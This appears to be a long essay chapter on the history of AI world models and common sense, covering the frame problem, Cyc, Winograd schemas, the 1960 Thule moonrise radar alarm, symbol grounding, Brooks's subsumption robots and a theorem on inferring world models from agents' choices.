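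Seymour Papert of MIT replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long draft with a chapter headed "Liars?" on Dreyfus's charges against Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders. In 1967 a chess program written at MIT beat Dreyfus, who had written that no program could play even amateur chess. The defeat embarrassed him but did little to weaken his argument about relevance, because he had said that a machine could in principle calculate every possibility in chess and that his objection there was only practical.

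### Three robots and a bomb

Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, thought that Dreyfus's complaints repeatedly came close to the frame problem without naming it. He used the term in its wider sense and saw it as a problem for anyone who wants to explain thinking. His 1984 paper *Cognitive Wheels* introduces the problem with a story about three robots.

The robot R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon, and R1's database contains that fact, but R1 does not infer that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb out too. STRIPS would make the same mistake if its description of pulling left out the wagon's load.

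The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the consequences of an action before taking it. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while it is still proving how many times the wheels will turn. A third robot, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of items to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb explodes again.

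Of the three robots, only R1 has a model that diverges from reality unnoticed, because the outcome it predicts leaves out the bomb. The other two have no false beliefs but run out of time. Dennett argues that better knowledge would not save them. R1D1 could have the correct probability for every effect of its actions, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to find the one about the bomb among all the others before the explosion.

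Dennett thought that people solve this without planning perfectly. They overlook obvious obstacles when they move a piano, and they get by partly because they check their progress as they go. He therefore suggested a modest standard, that a robot that makes midnight snacks should be surprised if somebody has glued the beer glass to the shelf. To be surprised, the robot must have expected the glass to lift, and it could expect an enormous number of things.

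### When to stop thinking

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued in 1983 that nobody can fix in advance which facts an action might affect. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he compared the problem to science, where evidence from any field may turn out to bear on a theory. The encyclopedia gives the example of a robot taking a cup from a cupboard. The robot has to update the cup's recorded location but not the teapot's, and if there is a spoon in the cup, it has to update the spoon's location too.

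Fast lookup does not remove the difficulty. In a fraction of a second, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody first has to realise that the two are worth combining.

Drew McDermott, co-author of the Yale shooting example, wrote that most symbolic programs in practice do what STRIPS did and update only the entries that an action is known to change. This avoids the endless proofs of the robot R1D1, but it can leave the spoon recorded in the cupboard when it is no longer there.

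McCarthy responded to Dennett's essay point by point in his notes *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985). He wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he thought non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved, and he liked McDermott's term "prediction problem" for the wider one. He also objected to Dennett's remark that a walking encyclopedia would walk over a cliff, despite all it knew about cliffs, unless its design let it find the right facts in time. McCarthy answered that an encyclopedia with only knowledge would not even walk, because it would also need a mechanism that reasons from its sentences to what it should do and then does it.

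McCarthy conceded that no such general reasoning program existed. He wrote that existing systems worked because somebody had debugged the particular facts in them, and that adding a true fact could make them start drawing false conclusions. He was writing about such systems in general, but his remark casts doubt on van Melle's claim that programmers could add or change single MYCIN rules without drastically affecting its performance. Programmers can easily edit separate rules but may not foresee how a new one will combine with 500 others.

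A different reply starts from bounded rationality, the idea that thinking takes time and effort, so a sensible agent stops before it has considered everything. *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) argues that people never weigh all the relevant evidence either. If you are planning a dinner for Granny and choose osso bucco because you remember that she likes Italian food, your choice is reasonable even if you forget that she once complained about the quality of veal.

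Fodor replied that if an agent may ignore most of what it knows, it still needs some way to determine which part to ignore. Sperber and Wilson propose that the mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice or remember, continues as long as the effort produces new conclusions, and then moves on. Evolution and learning have made what is easy to notice or remember useful more often than it would be by chance. Sperber and Wilson's proposal also deals with a strange property that Fodor invented. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on, so switching on the refrigerator changes every particle in the universe. Nothing further follows from a particle's being a fridgeon, so the mind has no reason to consider it.

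This is a plausible account of how people handle everyday life, but it doesn't say how to build the memory that makes useful facts easy to retrieve. It also predicts errors. Sperber and Wilson accept that such a system will abandon some lines of thought too early, and when it does, the agent can't know what the next step would have shown.

### Writing common sense down

Doug Lenat, a computer scientist, thought that programs lacked common sense mainly because nobody had given them enough of it. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and later continued it at his company, Cycorp. His staff wrote down what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows it. They used a logical language called CycL. In a simplified version, two assertions could be:

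(isa Patient7 Person): patient 7 is a person

(genls Person Animal): every person is an animal

Cyc's inference engine, its counterpart to Shakey's theorem prover, uses a general rule to combine them. If x belongs to one collection, and a second collection includes all of the first, then x belongs to the second. The engine concludes (isa Patient7 Animal). If someone adds the assertion that an animal dies if it loses too much water, the engine can conclude that patient 7 is in danger from severe fluid loss, even though nobody has entered anything about cholera. The same assertion could be used to plan a desert crossing, which is the kind of reuse that McCarthy found lacking in MYCIN's rules. Most of Cyc's general statements hold only by default, so the engine could withdraw its conclusion if someone added that a drip was replacing the fluid.

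A knowledge base of millions of statements is bound to contain conflicts. For example, vampires exist in *Dracula* but not in reality. Lenat's team therefore divided the knowledge base into microtheories, collections of assertions that share assumptions, such as a period, a subject or a work of fiction. Each microtheory should be consistent within itself but may contradict others. The division also reduces the search, because the engine can reason with a few microtheories instead of the whole base. However, the engine must first choose the right ones, which requires recognising the context, the step where Dreyfus located the regress.

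An early mistake by Cyc shows how explicit knowledge can help detect errors. Cyc processed a story about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor. It had assertions that people have no electrical parts, but it treated Fred and the razor as a single thing, "FredWhileShaving", which did have some. It generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. The question was absurd, but the conflict between two assertions had stopped the program and alerted its builders, whereas nothing in MYCIN conflicted with its rules about cholera.

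By the late 2010s Cyc held roughly 25 million assertions and had taken more than 1,000 person-years of work. The Cleveland Clinic used it to translate researchers' English questions into searches of patient records, and Cycorp built a program in which schoolchildren learn mathematics by teaching a simulated pupil. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) covered Lucid, a company set up to sell the technology more widely. In it, Lenat defended hand-written knowledge by contrasting games such as Go with long conversations that lead people to decisions about human life.

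Cyc never produced the general common sense that Lenat wanted, and people disagree about what its long history proves. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it "a magnificent experiment" that, if nothing else, demonstrated the need for frameworks beyond logic. Dreyfus thought that storing millions of facts was the easy part and that the real problem was knowing which of them mattered in a given situation. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, take the opposite lesson from language models, whose output is plausible but not necessarily correct. According to VentureBeat's *How LLMs could benefit from a decades long symbolic AI project*, they propose supplying curated knowledge and rules of thumb and having an inference engine deduce what follows. Marcus (2023), in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, describes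 his article with Lenat as a call to reconcile the two traditions.

The defenders have a point that a person can find and correct a false statement in Cyc. But the critics are right that four decades of work did not bring Cyc to the stage Lenat had hoped for, where it could learn most of the remaining knowledge by itself.

### Common sense learned from text

Language models acquired common sense by learning to predict text, rather than from assertions written by hand. Text reflects a great deal of everyday knowledge, even where that knowledge is unstated.

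In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of such knowledge, the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, and guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, so the test's designers expected that a machine would need to know something about objects and containers to do better.

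At a competition in 2016 the best program answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly. In 2019 the language model RoBERTa reached 90 per cent on the standard collection of 273 sentences, after extra training on WinoGrande, a new and much larger set of similar problems. On WinoGrande, RoBERTa scored 79 per cent and GPT-4 reached 87.5 per cent in 2023, compared with 94 per cent for people. By then Davis, Morgenstern and other researchers had accepted in a paper, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, that machines had beaten the test, but they denied that this had given the machines common sense.

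One reason for doubt is that word associations are enough to answer some of the sentences. Another is that models could earn credit for getting only one sentence of a pair right. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues controlled for these associations and gave credit only when a model got both sentences right. Models without special training then did no better than chance. Those models are now old, and the result does not carry over to current ones. But it shows that a model can score well on single sentences without relying on knowledge of trophies and suitcases.

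Newer tests put the everyday fact where a reader may overlook it. In one question from SimpleBench, a 2024 test, a woman puts four ice cubes in a frying pan in the first minute, five in the second, some in the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five a minute while the pan is frying an egg, and the test-taker must work out how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. An average of five over four minutes gives 20 cubes, all added by the end of the third. The correct answer is zero, because ice melts in a hot pan. A small group of people without specialist training averaged about 84 per cent on the whole test, compared with about 42 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and about 76 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

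Critics say such tests are collections of trick questions that measure whether a model notices the trick. In their view, a model that answers "20" has sensibly assumed that someone who supplies numbers wants a calculation. Supporters can reply that people face the same tricks and still do better. A rising score does little to settle the dispute, because a developer may have trained the model on similar questions.

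In February 2026 a shorter question circulated widely online: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Several leading chatbots recommended walking because the distance was short, though others pointed out that the car had to get there too. The models that failed almost certainly had the information that a car wash needs a car, but, like R1 with the bomb on its wagon, they did not apply it to the plan.

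## The 1960 moonrise alarm and the grounding of symbols

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar station at Thule, in north-west Greenland, reported a missile attack. The echoes came from the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. Nobody launched a missile, and the alarm later became a standard example in arguments about how far people can trust a computer's model of the world.

The best account of the alarm is Thomas Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified study for the US Air Defense Command. The Air Force drew up its requirement for the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) within weeks of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also reach America. The system was to give at least 15 minutes' warning, enough for bombers to take off. A missile would take about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union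 to the United States (Borning, 1987).

Thule had four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. They swept the sky with radar pulses in two flat fans, 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile climbing over the Arctic would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would estimate its path from the echoes. Screens at the Colorado Springs headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed an alarm level, the calculated launch and impact areas, and the minutes left until the next impact.

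The moon also climbs through both fans. A pulse radar measures distance by timing an echo's return. An echo from a missile at the edge of Thule's range, 2,500 nautical miles away, takes about 0.03 seconds. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. If the receiver matches the echo to one of those later pulses, the moon looks like a much closer object.

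According to Ray, the moon triggered alarm level five, the highest at the time, in NORAD's operations centre. It had entered the lower fan, and it entered the upper one 20 minutes later. No impact predictions followed, so the staff treated the alarm as false. Engineers then made a permanent change that kept moon echoes out of the computer. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues also report that there were no impact predictions in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a 1975 study for the Pentagon. They add that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, also treated the alarm as false. The two histories may draw on the same records.

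Other versions are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers poised on the runways and an engineer, Brainerd Holmes, woken to identify the moon as the cause by telephone. A television re-creation that Time also covered showed more than a hundred unknown objects on the screens. In Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), the radar reports an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. A book excerpt in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* places the alarm in the afternoon instead of at night and adds scrambled aircraft and fuelled missiles. None of these details appears in the two official histories. They could still be true, because both accounts are short and the armed forces had reason to play the incident down, but the official version is safer to rely on.

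### Who noticed the moon

This was an error in the vocabulary, like MYCIN's missing entry for fluid loss. The program had to classify the moon's echo as one of the things it could represent. The 1957 requirement specified a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, and Ray's summary of it does not mention the moon.

The staff in Colorado Springs compared the alarm level with the missing impact predictions, and Ray describes no program that did so. A real attack should have produced predictions, so their absence was a residual. The staff noticed it and acted on it, which exposed a divergence that the machinery had not detected on its own.

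The second clue was timing, since a missile with a 30-minute flight could hardly take 20 minutes to rise from one fan to the other. But anyone who waited for that evidence would have used up the 15 minutes' warning. Thule also lacked the tracking radars included in its original plans, which could follow a single object and reduce the rate of false alarms. Budget limits had delayed them, and construction of the first began only in the month of the alarm.

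### What a proof of correctness covers

In the 1980s the US Defense Department spent millions of dollars on program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program is correct. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that such a proof would not have prevented the Thule alarm.

A proof of this kind relates two descriptions. The specification states what the program should achieve, and the program sets out the steps. The proof shows that anything following the steps will satisfy the specification. Smith's example is a program that splits a number into factors:

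Specification: given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C

Somebody writes the program, proves that it meets the specification and runs it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, since 1 × 14 = 14, but the specification leaves out a condition that its author took for granted. Requiring that neither A nor B be 1 excludes this answer but still permits −1 and −14. Smith thought computer scientists should call what such a proof establishes "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because it shows only that two formal descriptions agree. He still valued attempting these proofs, because doing so often makes programmers notice what they have left vague.

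A person can check a factoring program's answer by multiplying the factors. A warning system is harder to check, because its program and specification both describe a model that the designers chose, and the model leaves things out. Smith gives the example of traffic lights that change when a detector under the road senses metal. Bicycles contain too little iron to trigger the detector, so the lights don't change for a waiting cyclist. Every usable model omits something, but the machine acts on the real world, including the parts its model omits.

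Smith therefore distinguished two relations, one between the program and the model, and one between the model and the world. Proofs cover the first, but he wrote that nobody had a theory of the second, where systems commonly fail. If the designers at Thule had written a formal specification that left out the moon, a program that matched it perfectly would still have raised the alarm. Simulation has the same limit because the simulated sky also comes from a model, and a simulator without a moon could not have exposed the fault.

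### Assumptions, tests and experience

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin replied in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996). He accepts that a proof doesn't generally guarantee that a program does what people intend, but points out that a specification can include its own assumptions. Instead of proving that a system does P, engineers can prove that "either the hardware has failed or the system does P". If P does not happen, they know to replace a circuit board rather than change the program. They can treat human operators the same way, by proving what the system will do if the operators follow their procedures.

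For Thule, such a specification might have stated that if every echo comes from a missile, a meteor or a disturbance in the atmosphere, the system raises the alarm only for missiles. The proof of this could be valid, but moonrise would make its assumption false. Writing the assumption down lets a reviewer ask what else reflects radar, although someone still has to think of the moon.

Ladkin also rejects Smith's claim that abstraction does "violence" to its subject, arguing that "My jacket is red" is true whether or not the speaker mentions the jacket's size. This is a fair point about statements that merely omit details, but the Thule program's omission of the moon mattered because its alarm was reliable only if nothing else in the sky looked like a missile. Ladkin concedes that in some cases, including missile warning, it may be impossible to establish precisely that a system does what its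 users intend. His clearest examples of complete proofs are mathematical calculations.

Smith agreed with his critics that experience provides evidence a proof cannot. He wrote that people accept programs mainly because they have worked reliably in place for some time. BMEWS improved through such experience. After the moonrise alarm, the next false alarms came from vehicles near the antennas and from signal generators used for maintenance. Engineers fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and moved the generators into screened rooms. Then satellites and their fragments set off alarms at Thule and the second site, in Alaska, until a modification in July 1961 stopped them.

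False alarms are easier to test for than missed attacks, because in peacetime every alarm is false. Test launches give some evidence of whether a warning system would detect a real attack. Wainstein and colleagues report that another American system, which bounced radio signals off the ionosphere, detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches in 1966 and 1967. Engineers can therefore measure how well a model fits the world even though Smith lacks a general theory, but such a measurement applies only to conditions like those of the test. Smith's paper ends with the warning that "there will always be another moon-rise", and satellites had already caused a similar problem at Thule within a year of the first one.

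### How a symbol gets its meaning

Smith was concerned with whole models, while other writers asked how a single symbol inside a computer comes to stand for anything. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the rules for matching these shapes to other shapes and passes out the results, which Chinese readers take for sensible answers, though he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program does no more than the man, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

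Some critics replied that the room as a whole understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he would still not understand Chinese. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle thought the cameras would only supply more symbols for the man to look up.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad took up this last exchange in 1990 and named the difficulty the symbol grounding problem. His example is a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unknown characters with more unknown characters, which Harnad compared to a merry-go-round. Somebody who already speaks another language might work out the meanings, because the words of that language are already connected to things. The example is easy to confuse with Searle's room,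 and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts the dictionary inside that room.

Harnad proposed building symbols up from the senses in stages:

1. The system forms iconic representations, internal copies of the patterns that objects make on its sensors. It can use them to compare one pattern with another.
2. From these it learns categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from others it might be confused with.
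3. It attaches a name, such as "horse" or "stripes", to each category. These names are the elementary symbols.
4. It combines them. If a zebra is a horse with stripes, somebody who has never seen a zebra can recognise one.

Harnad suggested neural networks for the second stage. His proposal answers Searle's reply about the robot, because the link between "horse" and a horse is no longer a symbol lookup. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), however, calls the symbol grounding problem ill-posed because it starts with symbols that a designer has already chosen and then asks how to attach them to the world. The survey also cites a paper in which the AI researcher Luc Steels declared the problem solved.

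The Thule station had something close to the connection Harnad describes between symbols and objects. Its radar pulse hit a real object and came back, and the equipment classified the echo by its features. The resulting report of a missile was still false, since grounding gives a symbol a meaning and therefore makes it possible for the symbol to be false. Harnad's second stage explains how this can happen. The features only have to separate a category from the alternatives that the system has met or its designers have considered, and at Thule those included meteors but not the moon.

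The alarm also shows that causes alone do not determine what a symbol means. If "missile" had meant whatever triggered the detector, the moon would have been a "missile" and the alarm would have been true. People count it as false because they built the detector to find missiles, and that purpose narrows the meaning to one of the things that can trigger it.

In 1979, by contrast, nothing in the sky caused the false alarm. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) reports that software simulating a Soviet attack somehow fed into NORAD's live warning display. The symbols on the screen looked just as they would have in an attack. Ten fighters took off, and a presidential adviser heard that 2,200 missiles were on their way. The error came to light because the other warning systems showed no launches. Smith, like early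 press reports, blamed a training tape loaded by mistake, but NORAD's commander later said that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

### The octopus and the language model

Language models raise the problem of Harnad's dictionary again, on a much larger scale. A text-only model learns from words people wrote, without having seen or touched what the words describe. The model represents words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, rather than as separate symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that this change does not by itself connect the vectors to the world.

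The best-known argument against such a connection is a thought experiment published in 2020 by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders.

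In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus that has learned only the patterns in two islanders' messages poses as one of them. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus may get by with a vague compliment. But when a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus cannot work out an answer because it has no idea what bears and sticks are. Bender and Koller concluded that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and something outside language.

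The bear is no longer a convincing test, because current models have read a great deal about bears and readily give advice about them, whereas the octopus had heard two people chatting. But Bender and Koller's argument about meaning does not depend on the octopus failing. They can say that good advice has meaning because the islander who reads it knows what a bear is.

Mollo and Millière answer with a different argument. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and consider referential grounding, in which an internal state refers to a particular thing in the world, to be central. On their account, this requires a suitable causal history, which need not pass through the system's own senses. People who dealt with bears wrote about them, and the patterns in that writing shaped the model. This causally connects bears to the model's internal states, but the Thule detector shows why a causal connection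 is not sufficient. Something must also give those states the function of tracking bears.

Human feedback can supply that. After the initial training, developers have people rate a model's answers and adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. If the raters reward true statements, the training selects internal states partly for how accurately they represent the world, and a false answer counts as an error by the model's own standard. Mollo and Millière think that some models achieve referential grounding in limited domains even without this step. They also argue that cameras and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that they reach this conclusion without taking a position on whether the models understand anything.

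This is a plausible account of how words in a text-trained model could refer to things. It is weakest where it relies on raters, who can reward only what seems true to them. Where they can't check an answer, the training may favor whatever sounds right. Even if the account is correct, the model would have what Thule had, symbols that mean something but aren't guaranteed to be true.

In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad accepts that ChatGPT performs far better than anyone expected, but denies that it understands, because it lacks a direct sensory connection between words and things. He suggests that it benefits indirectly from the grounding of the people who wrote its training text.

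Researchers can test part of the dispute by measuring how much a model can learn about the physical world from text. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how text-only models arrange colour words with a map of how people perceive colours, and found significant agreement. Evidently, people's descriptions preserve some of the structure of what they see. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of several language models. The ratings covered qualities such as how emotional a word is, how strongly people experience the thing by sight or smell, and which parts of the body they use with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities unrelated to the senses or movement, less close on the senses, and least close on movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the visual ratings.

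These results suggest that text carries physical knowledge unevenly and that images supply some of what is missing. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the models in the 2025 study are now old, and those trained on images also differed from the others in other ways. Tests that use only text also cannot show whether a model connects words to objects. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) asks models to construct a meaning for an invented word, "kluben". A good answer shows skill in relating words to one another, which a person with only Harnad's dictionary could also acquire. To find out whether a model can connect "heavy" to a particular object, a tester has to put the object in front of its camera and see what it does.

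## Brooks's robots, built without a central world model

Between 1986 and 1991, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed avoiding outdated world models by building robots without a central one. A robot that stores no description of a room has none to go out of date when someone moves a box. When it needs to know whether something is in its way, it reads its sensors again. Brooks called this using the world as its own model. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that the world is always up to date, so the difficulty is to sense the right parts of it often enough.

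At the time, most researchers divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution, as Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. Sensing produced a world model that the planner worked from, as Shakey's did. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, the memo behind his best-known paper of 1986, Brooks (1985) instead divided the system into layers by behaviour. The first three layers were for avoiding objects, wandering and exploring. Each new layer was added to a robot that already worked. He called this design the subsumption architecture because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one.

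### Avoid, wander, explore

The avoid layer used a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance from echoes. One module turned each set of readings into a map of the obstacles around the robot at that moment. Another treated every obstacle as a force pushing the robot away. The force fell with the fifth power of distance, so an object half as far away pushed 32 times as hard. When the combined force was large enough, a module named "runaway" commanded the motors to move the robot away. A separate module sent a halt signal whenever something was dead ahead, whether or not the robot was moving.

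The wander layer chose a new heading about every ten seconds. It added this heading to the forces from the avoid layer below, which kept the robot roughly on course while steering it around obstacles. Its command then replaced runaway's on the connection to the motors and blocked further commands from runaway for a fixed time. Brooks called this suppression, and used inhibition for blocking a module's output without replacing it. The avoid layer kept running, with no information about the layer above it. If the wander layer stopped sending commands, the block expired and runaway controlled the motors again.

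The explore layer was meant to pick out distant places with cameras and head for them. In 1985 Brooks had not finished the vision programs and the robot was not ready for tests, so he gave the layer two destinations in a simulation. The layer replaced the random headings with its own and left the lower layers to steer around obstacles. To take control, it first halted the motors and blocked parts of the lower layers for two seconds. During that time the robot could not dodge anything approaching it.

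This layer reintroduced a belief that could be false, the robot's estimate of its own position. It used dead reckoning to determine whether the robot had arrived, and it had no information about wheel slip. The simulator added an error of up to 5 per cent to every turn and forward movement. A 90-degree turn could therefore be off by 4.5 degrees, which would put the robot nearly 80 cm off course after another 10 m. The simulated robot did not reach its destinations exactly, but went back to wandering once its estimated position was close enough. The error was still unlikely to make the robot hit a wall, because the avoid layer used no stored position.

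In his memo, Brooks still calls map-making crucially important and reserves the next two levels for building a map and noticing changes in it. Over the next few years, he moved to the stronger position that a robot could manage without such a map.

### Herbert collects a can

Jonathan Connell, who worked in Brooks's group, built a robot called Herbert that looked for drink cans in the laboratory's offices. His report, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, describes more than 40 independent behaviours spread over 24 processors. The arm began to reach when its behaviours detected that the wheels had stopped, without any message from the behaviour that had lined the robot up with a can. The hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers.

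| Stage | What a planner like Shakey's would store | What Herbert used |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching a can | ON(CAN1, TABLE2) and the table's position | A laser scan showing the shape of a can |
| Starting the arm | AT(ROBOT, TABLE2) | Wheels that had stopped turning |
| Closing the hand | The can's calculated position | An interrupted infrared beam |
| Going home | The robot's position and a route on a map | A compass and proximity sensors |

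If somebody took the can while the robot was approaching, a planner that relied on its database would still send the arm to the table, just as Shakey would have tried to push a box that was no longer there. Herbert's laser would stop detecting a can, and the robot would have no remaining representation of one. If a person put a can straight into Herbert's hand, the can would break the beam, the hand would close, and the robot would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

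But each signal in the right-hand column worked only if one of Connell's assumptions was true. Stopped wheels normally meant that a can was within reach, but they could also mean that the robot was stuck. The beam could not distinguish a can from a stapler. These errors resemble the one at Thule, where the moon set off a missile detector. Herbert's assumptions were built into the connections between its sensors and motors, so Connell could not look for a false sentence in a database, as Shakey's programmers could.

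### Things out of sight

Brooks hoped to reach human intelligence by adding layers. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that perceive and move about than to get from those animals to people, so he argued that reasoning should be fairly easy to add once perception and movement work. The philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh doubted this in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991). He grants that a creature can do a startling amount without concepts if its senses are tuned to its task, but he thinks there is a limit to what it can do without them.

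This design reaches its limit when the present scene does not determine the right action. Kirsh's examples include taking precautions against a future danger, responding to things the agent cannot sense, and predicting what another agent will do. Suppose Herbert had to leave the cans in one office because their owner was coming back for them. Those cans would look the same as cans it should collect, so sensing them more often would not help. Herbert would need to store the fact that the owner was coming back for them, which could become false if she changed her mind.

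Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued that no list of rules could settle which facts are relevant, welcomed Brooks's move away from internal models. But he concluded in a 2007 essay that such robots "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem. They respond to a small, fixed set of features their sensors can detect, so they never have to work out what else might be relevant. Connell had decided in advance what was relevant for Herbert. Dreyfus was right about the wider frame problem, but avoiding the narrower one is a perfectly good result, because a robot that stores few facts has few to carry forward.

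In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) replied that critics had misread him as banning every representation. He rejected central, symbolic representations but accepted partial models inside the layers. This makes his position easier to defend, but a partial model, like a central one, can go out of date.

Oren Etzioni objected to the emphasis on robots. His reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, proposes operating systems and databases as real environments for studying agents. Brooks's advice to look again is often easy to follow there, because a program can list a folder's contents with one command.

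Maja Matarić, another member of Brooks's group, reintroduced a map in her robot Toto. Toto followed the laboratory walls using sonar and a compass, and recorded landmarks such as corridors and stretches of wall. Each landmark had its own small behaviour, linked to those of its neighbours, and no program held the whole map. When somebody chose a destination, that landmark's behaviour sent out a signal that spread from neighbour to neighbour, and Toto headed in the direction from which the signal arrived by the shortest route. Toto could therefore go to places it could not currently sense, which answers part of Kirsh's objection.

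Toto's design also followed the principle in Brooks's 1985 memo that maps should record how places relate to each other, because errors accumulate in absolute coordinates. But if somebody blocked a corridor while Toto was elsewhere, the links through it would remain in its map, and the robot could find out only by going there. The map restored the ability to plan, but those plans could rely on links that no longer existed.

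Gat describes the compromise that many robot builders adopted. They split the software into three kinds of program: those that store nothing, those that remember the past and those that predict the future. The programs that store nothing keep the robot from hitting things while the others work with information that may be out of date.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that even a policy, the part of an agent that picks actions, can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind contrast a version of this idea with Brooks's view that intelligence needs no explicit representation of the world. They prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to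 actions, and that an outsider can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and a route from every state to every other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and never changes over time. The agent sees the current state perfectly and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching a state eventually or getting a certain result on the next step, and some goals can be met by completing any one of several sequences.

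Two numbers describe the agent's competence. The first, n, is the largest number of subgoals it can handle in sequence. The second, δ, is its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For every goal of up to n subgoals, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could achieve.

The proof is a procedure for questioning such an agent. Take a sticky door that opens on 7 pushes in 10 and then swings shut. An outsider who has never seen the door can find this figure as follows:

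1. Give the agent a goal that involves pushing the door ten times, with two alternatives. It succeeds if the door opens at most r times, or if the door opens more than r times, but it must commit itself to one alternative with its first action.
2. Record which first action it chooses.
3. Repeat this for each value of r from 0 to 10 and find where the choice switches.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Best choice |
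|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

An optimal agent switches at 7, so the outsider estimates the probability as about 7 in 10. More pushes give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but its limited failure rate keeps the switch within a certain range. By asking the same questions about every state, action and result, the outsider can recover the whole set of probabilities, which is a model of the environment's dynamics.

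If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with δ at 0.1, the bound is 0.22 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. Quadrupling n − 1 halves the bound. Longer goals can also make up for poor performance. An agent with δ at 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, still has a bound of 0.06 if n is 1,001. For agents close to optimal, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

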